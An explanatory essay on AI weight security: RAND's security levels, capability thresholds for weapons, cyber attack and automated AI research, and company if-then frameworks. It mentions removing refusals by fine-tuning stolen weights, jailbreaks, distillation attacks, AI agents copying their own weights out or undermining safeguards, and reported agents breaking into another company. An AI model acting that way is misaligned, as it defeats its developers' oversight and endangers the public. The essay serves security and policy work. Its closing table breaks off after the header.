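# The order in which dangerous AI capabilities arrive, and when model weights need strict security

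## Model weights, dangerous capabilities and security levels

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies the file can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. AI companies and governments expect that some models may become able to help make biological weapons, carry out serious cyber attacks, or automate AI research itself, and these abilities may not arrive at the same time. Security strong enough to stop major states' intelligence services from stealing the file may take years to build, so the order in which the abilities arrive affects how early a company has to start.

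### What a thief gains

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. RAND focuses on weights because the computing power, training data and researchers' improvements that make a model expensive all go into them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief might be able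 to infer it from them anyway.

Ordinary customers use the model through an online service. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also filter its inputs and outputs and monitor for abuse. A thief who runs the model on private machines avoids the filters and monitoring. The trained refusals are still in the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), and notes that the thief also skips the original training run.

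Open-weight models provide good evidence for this, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which gives every user the same access a thief would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from these models. A malicious user can fine-tune the model for harmful work, delete the code that blocks misuse, or undo earlier safety training. The report adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Studying a stolen model would presumably work just as well. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance.

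How much a thief gains by stealing the weights depends on how well the online service's own safeguards work. Karnofsky (2024) judged in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that users could still "jailbreak" commercial models, or talk them into helping with nearly any task. Where this is true, a customer who can jailbreak the model already gets much of what a thief would, but without the privacy or the ability to retrain it freely. A serious gap in either the security of the weights or the service's safeguards therefore leaves the dangerous capability within reach.

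A theft also cannot be undone. The developer cannot recall the stolen file or find out how many copies exist. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. Delaying a theft is still useful. Karnofsky points out that if better security delays a state by some months, the developer may have a stronger system by the time the thief has the old one. But a company cannot repair the loss by improving its security afterwards, so it matters a great deal when protection is ready.

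The techniques and know-how that make training more efficient are also worth stealing, and are the subject of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns them can save years. These insights are harder to guard than weights, because someone can pass one on in a conversation, while weights run to terabytes and a company can keep them on a few monitored servers.

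### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them and defines a security level (SL) for each class. The sizes in the table come from RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. For each level, the table gives one example measure from a much longer list. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the operation | One typical measure |
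|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
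| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

SL4 and SL5 together are strict security, the protection meant to hold against state attackers. The gap between the two levels is large. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each mount an SL4-class operation more than 100 times a year, while the SL5 class covers only the handful of operations those states care about most. RAND also defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that class's operations), but a system at SL5 as one that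 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its class.

To decide what each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They run from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins and military takeover. In one of them, distillation, the attacker trains a model on the outputs of someone else's, which requires no break-in. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

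Experts then helped RAND score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. In an example from RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 percent chance with the same attack.

These figures are for attacks on a victim with ordinary SL1 protection, so they don't estimate a state's chance against a well-defended AI company. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each figure is also for a single operation. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. This is only a rough guide, because repeated attacks on one company would not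 be fully independent.

The scores are also least reliable for state attackers, the ones strict security is meant to stop. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, whose estimates converged for the three lower classes of attacker but diverged for the two state classes. The experts disagreed even more about defenses. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between such positions, and nobody can check them against a public record because most top-priority state operations never come to light.

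In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Later work has proposed ways to get closer to it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could use proven technology to build a very secure facility for running finished models if they accepted fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. But in December 2026 ProtoThema, citing the Financial Times, still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3.

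### Which capabilities call for protection

RAND's scale relates protective measures to attackers, but it doesn't specify which models need which level. To decide that, a company or government needs a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it says stronger protection is necessary. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model reaches the threshold, and to delay the model if they are not. Several AI companies have published frameworks along these lines.

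Karnofsky calls such thresholds tripwires and proposes six candidates. Each describes an AI model able to do one of the following:

- advise a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- help a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging chemical or biological weapons;
- make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- raise a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the standard of the top intelligence services;
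- dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automate AI research and development, or dramatically accelerate it.

Each capability on the list had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. It also had to be one that might emerge fairly soon and that cheap precautions would not fix. Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch based on informal estimates and conversations with experts. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and is financially exposed to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The discussion below leaves out persuasion because Karnofsky finds its harm hard to quantify and thinks that in some cases the best response may be to allow it widely, which securing model weights would not help with. The other five capabilities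 fall into three groups.

**Chemical and biological weapons.** This heading covers two abilities. The first is helping a novice make a known agent. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise, whom the model advises as well as a human specialist could. The danger is that many more people could make such an agent. The second ability is helping people with some expertise make something new or much worse, at the level that a well-resourced team of top specialists could have reached in 2023.

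The measure in both cases is uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's or group's chance of doing harm compared with having no access to it. An uplift study would let two groups use search engines and textbooks, give the model to one and not to the control group, and set both a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as the harmful one. A model that recites facts already in the textbooks might score well on a quiz but provide very little uplift.

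**Cyber attack.** This capability also has a broad version, matching a top intelligence service across whole remote operations, and a narrow one, finding and exploiting software flaws far faster than people can. Karnofsky thinks the narrow version arguably suits language models. For biological weapons, he takes the trillions of dollars lost to COVID-19 as a guide to the damage. He is less sure about the damage from cyber attacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and patch the flaws first.

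**Automated AI research** means AI systems doing most or all of the work of improving AI, or sharply speeding it up. A model crosses Karnofsky's threshold by either doing everything the main research teams at a top AI company do, at similar total cost, or making AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. This capability doesn't injure anyone directly, but it could make the other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, along with abilities that no one has set a threshold for yet, and leave less time to prepare for any of them.

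### What "order" means, and three dates

A capability arrives when a model first crosses the threshold set for it, so the order of arrival depends partly on where people set the thresholds. Suppose the cyber threshold is matching an intelligence service at hacking. If the biological threshold is answering specialist questions about weapons, a model could cross it long before any model crosses the cyber threshold. If the biological threshold is instead guiding an amateur through the whole process, the same sequence of models might cross the cyber threshold first. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that "biology comes first" unless they know both thresholds.

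Tests also leave uncertainty about when a capability arrives. Karnofsky suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that a developer could practically run, such as having a model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no harder practical test would remain to show this, so he argues that developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. A developer may therefore declare a threshold crossed once its tests stop being reassuring, even if the model still lacks the capability.

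Even with the lines fixed, each capability has three dates.

The first is when a model with the capability exists inside a company. Theft is possible from that day, even if the public has not heard of the model. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, and three of them (training, research and internal use) can come before any release.

The second is when the company releases the model. Customers can then try to misuse it through the service, so refusals and monitoring begin to matter. A company that waits until release to secure the weights leaves them exposed for as long as it uses the model internally beforehand.

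The third is when an open-weight model matches it. After that, stealing the closed model for this capability gains a thief little, because a free substitute exists. RAND likewise says that securing particular copies of a published model no longer has any value. The delay before this happens is the open-weight lag. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than one year and shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months, though it cites a 2025 estimate for that.

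The period in which weight security can hold back a given capability runs from the first date to the third. If, for illustration, a company used a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model caught up six months after release, the period would last nine months. The overall lag between open-weight and closed models may differ from the lag for a particular danger. For instance, an open-weight developer who filters hazardous biology out of the training data might match a closed model at programming but stay well behind it on weapons. A thief could also shorten the period by posting stolen weights online.

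The order in which capabilities arrive matters for security because different capabilities attract different thieves. A model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen is most useful to people without a weapons programme, and RAND places even well-resourced terrorist organisations in the class of attackers that SL3 should stop. Once a model can improve a state's weapons programme, Karnofsky wants protection that resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal it. He expects strong cyber capability to attract foreign intelligence services too, and one stolen generation of models might help them steal the next. The risk grows further with automated AI research, because a state far behind in AI could steal the weights and quickly become competitive, or even pull ahead if it spent more and worried less about safety. He would therefore want those weights safe from strong and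 well-funded espionage programmes. These distinctions are rough, since states may also want weapons advice, and a terrorist group has no need to steal a model that somebody else has already put online.

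## The view that security should rise in steps as each capability appears

On this view, a company should match the security of its weights to what its models can do. It needs SL3 once a model can help amateurs make weapons, and strict security only when a model has abilities that a state would mount a serious operation to steal. Each step is an if-then commitment. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began working out the idea in 2023. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to write such policies, according to a talk by METR's policy director, Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025).

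### The case for steps

The argument starts from who is likely to misuse models first. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic expected AI to raise the risk from non-state attackers before any others. This is plausible for weapons advice, because a state with a weapons programme already employs specialists. If the first dangerous models mostly attract non-state thieves, SL3 is enough protection against them, and a company can build stronger security later.

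Security at these levels takes many staff and slows other work. Some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and Painter reports talking to someone who feared having to halt a 30-person team's research and move everybody onto security. A large company has the staff, but strict security would slow most of its work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy, judged in early 2026 that the company had no plausible way to make its weights safe from state-backed attackers within about two years. It would have to pause development, possibly for years, or restrict the use of its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

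In his 2024 sketch of tripwires, Karnofsky gives a rule for weighing such costs. A protection is worthwhile if it reduces the expected damage from a model by more than it costs, counting delays to the model's useful applications as part of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of today's model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 million, so a $1 billion strict-security programme would cost far more than the damage it could prevent. If next year's model raises the chance to 1 in 20, the expected damage is $5 billion, and the same programme would cost a fifth of the damage it could prevent. Supporters of the stepwise view want the company to buy the programme when next year's model is near, and they trust the company to recognise that point by testing its models.

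Conditional rules also let people cooperate even if they disagree about how fast AI is improving. As Painter argues, somebody who thinks that dangerous capabilities are far away, or imaginary, has little reason to object to a rule that applies only once a model has them. The rule never requires anything if the sceptic is right, and otherwise the company has worked out its response in advance. This works best for protections that a company can put in place quickly. If strict security takes years to build, the company has to start paying for it before any model reaches the trigger, which gives the sceptic a reason to object.

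The rules may also change how a company spends its money before it reaches the next capability. Painter describes leaders who see model development as essential to the company, and security as good but not clearly connected to the product. Once the company has promised not to pass a given capability without a given level of security, unfinished security work could delay the next model, so these leaders have a reason to hire for it now. Painter says he has seen this happen, although he advises many of these companies and gives no figures. Karnofsky reports the same effect at Anthropic, where the policy prompted a concerted effort on weight security, much of it on limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

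### The order built into company frameworks

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond exactly to RAND's levels. ASL-3 was for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The policy contained little detail about ASL-4 and ASL-5, but according to Karnofsky, people generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers.

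In March 2025 Anthropic revised the thresholds that called for more than its existing ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate entry-level AI research work, and AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which is roughly the combined progress from more computing power and better algorithms. The split affects when strict security would begin, because a model would presumably reach AI R&D-4 well before AI R&D-5, and people associated state-proof security with AI R&D-5.

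Two months later Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 a revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general, along with any insider a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 covers employees with access, so the ASL-3 standard was now weaker than SL3 on this point. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. Karnofsky thinks it was never realistic to stop sophisticated technical staff with authorised access in the time available. He may be right, but the episode also shows a weakness of stepwise rules. If a capability arrives before a company is ready, the company can lower the requirement.

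OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The table compares the two companies' triggers as of mid-2025.

| Company and domain | Trigger | Required protection |
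|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Helps novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security, with sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope |
| Anthropic, weapons | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | More than ASL-3; people generally read it as protection from state-backed theft |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI R&D-4: fully automates entry-level research | A written case on the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and how Anthropic has reduced them |
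| Anthropic, AI research | AI R&D-5: dramatically speeds up effective scaling | More than ASL-3; people generally read it as protection from state-backed theft |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | High security controls |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards and security |
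| OpenAI, cyber | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High security controls |
| OpenAI, cyber | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | The same halt |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | High security controls |
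| OpenAI, AI research | Critical: fully automates AI research | The same halt |

Anthropic's thresholds reflect an expectation that models will help novices build weapons before they can help a state's weapons programme or greatly accelerate AI research. The company can therefore wait to adopt security that can stop state attackers until a model can do either of these. OpenAI requires the same High security in all three domains, so it doesn't need to predict which capability will reach High first. The controls must be in place once the first one does, and models that later reach High in the other domains require no new level of security.

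The High controls include round-the-clock monitoring by staff, outside audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. OpenAI aligns them with general standards such as ISO 27001 but doesn't name a RAND level. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks the company to state which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic does. Without such a statement, outsiders can't place the High standard on RAND's scale or judge how far it is from strict security.

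OpenAI does allow some lead time. It describes the High threshold for AI research as an early milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the large security investments that a Critical model will need. The Critical threshold may come late. A model can meet it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by delivering a new generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, a model would meet this second test only after the company had made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. A company that began work on strict security only then would be very late.

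Google DeepMind numbers its "critical capability levels" within each domain. Its 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, included "Bio amateur enablement level 1", for a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. Painter recalled that the February 2025 update made Google's commitments depend partly on what other developers did, though he warned that he might be misquoting it. He approved of the candour because it would let companies tell governments that they had written good rules and needed help only with coordination.

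Other policies have similar escape clauses. Under METR's original proposal, a developer that believed the risk from everyone else's AI was already intolerably high could continue past its own limits if it told the authorities so and pressed for government action. Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to pass their limits because a rival had done so. An if-then commitment with such a clause is a weaker guarantee of security than the table suggests, particularly for a company in a close race.

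The frameworks have also kept changing. In a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023.

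### The grey zone

The main objection comes from Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. The original plan assumed that a developer would see when a model had crossed a threshold. He now thinks there is a wide "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. His example is Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company activated in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

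A company in the grey zone can add protections as soon as it can no longer show that a model is safe, but it may then bear the burden of them long before anyone needs them. This was manageable for Anthropic with ASL-3 measures. With strict security, acting early might mean stopping development for years on evidence that rivals and governments find unpersuasive. Karnofsky expects that most people would think a company that did this alone was raising a false alarm.

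With open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models, a developer that spends nine months or more looking for proof of danger before it adopts strict security could miss most of the period in which that security would have helped.

Karnofsky also worries that triggers with severe consequences could distort the tests for them. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. That would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good, so everyone involved had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't reached that level. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

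Defenders can answer that precautionary rules are meant to make companies act on ambiguous evidence, and that these rules have produced real protections. Karnofsky himself believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on weapons topics better than they would have without something like the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking its promises but still counts the ASL-3 safeguards as a success, along with the policy's influence on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and state legislation. This is good evidence that the rules change what companies do, but weaker evidence that they improve weight security, because resistance to jailbreaks doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

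OpenAI's Astra model is a more direct case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It began adding encryption and other protections for the weights, isolated its testing environments, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Because the trigger was precautionary, the extra protection had begun 25 days before OpenAI was sure it was necessary.

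The grey zone was much shorter here than in biology, probably because cyber ability is easier to test. OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and could see that the exploits worked. Nobody can safely run a similar test of whether a model's advice would produce a biological weapon. OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because its threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and its published examples cover only a few. But the contrast suggests that stepwise security is more practical for cyber attack than Karnofsky's biology example implies.

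OpenAI's next steps are less encouraging for the stepwise view. Its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until it had specified Critical safeguards and security controls. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks. It then continued smaller work under tighter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

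*Path to Astra* covers severe cyber harm from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model itself, but does not treat theft of the weights as a separate route to harm. Most of the safeguards it describes are refusals, filters and monitoring. If the December press estimate of OpenAI's security is right, a model crossed the company's highest cyber threshold while its weights had, at best, protection suited to stopping criminals rather than states.

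More recent delays have also been short. Anthropic has put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it meets safety standards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Companies have shown that they will stop for weeks to improve their protections, but not that they would stop for as long as strict security might take.

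### Tests that prove inability

Every step in these policies depends on knowing that a model has not yet reached the next threshold. Painter calls the usual justification for this claim an inability argument. Testers give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and treat the failures as an upper limit on what it can do. A failure is informative if the dangerous capability requires the task, because a model that can't do the task can't have the full capability. If the model passes, it may or may not have the dangerous capability, so the testers need a harder task.

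Such tasks are getting harder to make. Painter gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take expert researchers eight hours. Language models already performed about as well on them as the human experts did in their first two hours. Painter concluded in early 2025 that models might soon master even day-long tasks that had taken testers months to design. If a developer's models pass all its tasks, it no longer has evidence for staying on the current step, even if the models are still some way from being dangerous.

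Anthropic had this difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not rest entirely on that judgement.

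Companies can also overstate what their tests show. Painter distinguishes exploring what a model can do from running tests hard enough to establish a limit on its capabilities, and thinks a company can easily present the first as the second. He would like to see more outside scrutiny, such as a colleague's review of OpenAI's biology tests.

He suggests several substitutes for quick automated tests, including laboratory trials with human participants, records of how much a company's own researchers use its models, and incident reports. These may measure the danger more directly, but some arrive later. An incident report is evidence that a capability already exists, and by then a thief may have the weights.

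OpenAI has since proposed shared industry standards based on a more general measure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or at hacking, so a company would still need separate tests to know which thieves the model is likely to attract.

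Painter expects developers to rely less on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities and more on controls, such as monitoring its outputs and training it to behave well. These controls may be adequate while the model stays on the company's own servers, but they stop working if the weights are stolen. Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to rely much more on keeping the weights secure.

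## The view that automated AI research sets the deadline for strict security

A developer that can't test well for a dangerous capability may still be able to argue that its models are some distance from having it. Automated AI research would weaken that argument for every capability at once, because nobody could be sure how fast the next models would improve. Some people therefore treat the arrival of automated research as the deadline for strict security. They also expect the thief to be a state with a great deal of computing power, a kind of thief that SL3 is not meant to stop. They worry that a theft would shrink the leading developer's margin over its rivals, leaving it less time to be careful.

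### Why other capabilities become hard to rule out

Some early company policies mentioned a different danger, autonomous replication, in which a model spreads across the internet and pays for its own computing through fraud. Painter, speaking for himself rather than for METR, says he came to see automated research as the more important turning point because it makes the rate of progress hard to bound. A company whose AI agents are improving its AI can't confidently rule out any capability, including helping with biological weapons or cyber attacks. He says companies rarely ask him why they should test for automated research, and he thinks many find the reasoning intuitive.

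A test result is reassuring only for a limited time. If a company's best model is about a year of ordinary progress short of a biological threshold, testing every three months leaves a comfortable margin. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, the company would reach the threshold in about five weeks and could cross it between two tests. The company could test more often, but to choose the right interval it would need to know how fast progress had become.

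This argument applies more to future models than to the one that automates the research. That model may be poor at biology, and the company can still test it. A thief who copies it gets the model's current abilities and a means of producing better ones, but producing them takes time and computing power. Faster research also may not improve every ability equally. Advice on biological weapons may depend on laboratory experience that better algorithms can't supply, whereas a company can train and test hacking ability entirely on computers. So the argument is probably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

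Karnofsky similarly treats automated AI research as an early warning. AI that could carry out research in many fields might create many separate risks, and he uses the tripwire for AI research as a proxy for them instead of writing one for each field.

Painter thinks a company with a model that can automate research might need security against states, or else a convincing argument that it can control the model or that the model's goals are safe. He warns that such an argument may not be technically possible yet.

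### Who would steal a research model

Asking a stolen model for advice takes little computing power, and a terrorist group that wanted instructions for a weapon might need the model only briefly. Improving AI takes far more computing power, since even automated researchers have to run experiments and train new models. A criminal gang could do little with a model capable of AI research except sell it, but a state with large data centres could start using it for that research immediately.

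A theft might help a state most if it has the chips but lacks the researchers. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented workforce, and that a leaked system can keep becoming more capable after the leak. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Its authors work at institutions in the United States, Canada and China, so researchers on both sides of the US-China rivalry share this concern.

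If the model is as valuable as this view implies, a state would probably make stealing it a top priority, and the company would need SL5 rather than SL4. Some experts doubt that any defence can stop such an operation. If they are right, even a company that starts early can't fully meet the deadline.

Besides protection against states, Clymer and colleagues want security that stops AI systems from copying their own weights out of the company. RAND's attacker classes describe operations by people, but an AI research agent already works inside the company's systems, and its duties may include security engineering. Clymer and colleagues therefore want safeguards that work even if the company's own agents try to undermine them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

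The deadline also applies to models in internal use, and a company might keep its best research model to itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to companies developing powerful models in secret and announcing them only at release, because this may expose the public to risks it doesn't know about. According to Clymer and colleagues, the US and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before external deployment in 2025 and could not track those in internal use. A foreign intelligence service could have learned about such a model before the developer's own government did.

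### A "natural deadline" with two thresholds

Clymer and colleagues write that the point when AI agents have strong autonomous research and engineering abilities defines a "natural deadline" for preparing safety, security and governance measures against extreme risks. In their detailed recommendations, however, they distinguish automating research from rapid improvement, and they ask for strict security only by the time rapid improvement becomes possible.

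Research counts as automated when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By that point, Clymer and colleagues want the company to understand in detail how its systems are trained and tested, and to be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

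The threshold for rapid improvement is potentially higher. AI agents cross it if they can reach catastrophic capabilities under all of these conditions:

- they do it quickly, for example within a year;
- they use less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training;
- they need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

A catastrophic capability is one that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By the time agents can reach it this way, the developer should have security that withstands very well-resourced attackers, insiders and its own AI systems. It should also be promptly telling its home government about any new catastrophic risks. The limit on computing power, 100 times a leading developer's training run, is so high that only a state or one of the largest companies could supply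 anything near it, which is another reason to expect the thief to be a state.

Clymer and colleagues describe two ways rapid improvement might happen. Agents could improve their own algorithms, which would make them better at improving them further. Or a model could generate training data, learn from it, and then generate better data. They call both hypotheses speculative and say that AI may never cross this threshold. By their account, a company could automate most of its research and still not need strict security.

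The long preparation time is a good reason to use the earlier threshold as the deadline anyway. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. Suppose a company automates its research and waits to see whether rapid improvement follows, which it does six months later. If strict security takes two years and the company starts only then, its weights are exposed for two years during the most dangerous period. If it had started when it automated its research, they would still be exposed for 18 months. To be ready by either threshold, it has to start well before it automates its research.

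Clymer and colleagues think developers will probably see the automation of their own work coming, because they can track how much code their agents write, how long a task the agents can complete, and how helpful staff find them. They recommend tightening security step by step as automation increases. This is close to the stepwise view, except that a company would respond to gradual changes in its own work instead of waiting for a model to pass or fail a test. They describe their thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action, so the thresholds don't commit any company to anything.

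Automated research sets the deadline only if nothing else requires strict security sooner. If a model can substantially improve a state's weapons programme before any model automates research, the deadline comes earlier.

### How a theft shrinks the leader's margin

The LessWrong forum user tlevin gives a worked example of the harm a theft could do. In it, a leading company or country has an AI agent that can automate 90 percent of AI research tasks. At full speed, the leader is eight months from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Training a much better model with the agent would take four months, and that model would take another four to produce a superintelligent one.

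A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power. If it obtains the weights of the first model, it can follow the same path, but each of the two steps takes it 20 months instead of four, for a total of 40. The leader can't be sure of this estimate because it doesn't know how efficiently the rival works, and it fears the rival could finish in as few as five months.

Neither side can reliably check a promise such as "we will spend half our computing power on safety". If both are countries, each fears that the other's superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence and could end in a takeover. The leader therefore plans for the shortest time it thinks plausible, which is five months. It needs eight months even at full speed, so it feels unable to slow down at all.

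If the weights are safe, the rival first has to build a comparable model of its own. The leader expects this to take 18 months, with an 80 percent chance that it takes between 12 and 24. Adding the same five months to the low end gives the leader 17 months. It could then devote more than half of its computing power to safety and use the extra time to negotiate with the rival. The 17-month figure is cautious because it adds two low estimates, which are unlikely to both come true.

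The table below varies the rival's computing power and keeps the other assumptions fixed. The rival's time for each step is four months divided by its share of the leader's computing power, and the leader's fears scale in the same way. The last column uses a much shorter catch-up time of three months. The leader's path takes eight months in every case.

| Rival's computing power | Rival's expected time after theft | Shortest time the leader fears after theft | Shortest time if weights are safe and catching up takes 12 months | Shortest time if weights are safe and catching up takes 3 months |
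|---|---|---|---|---|
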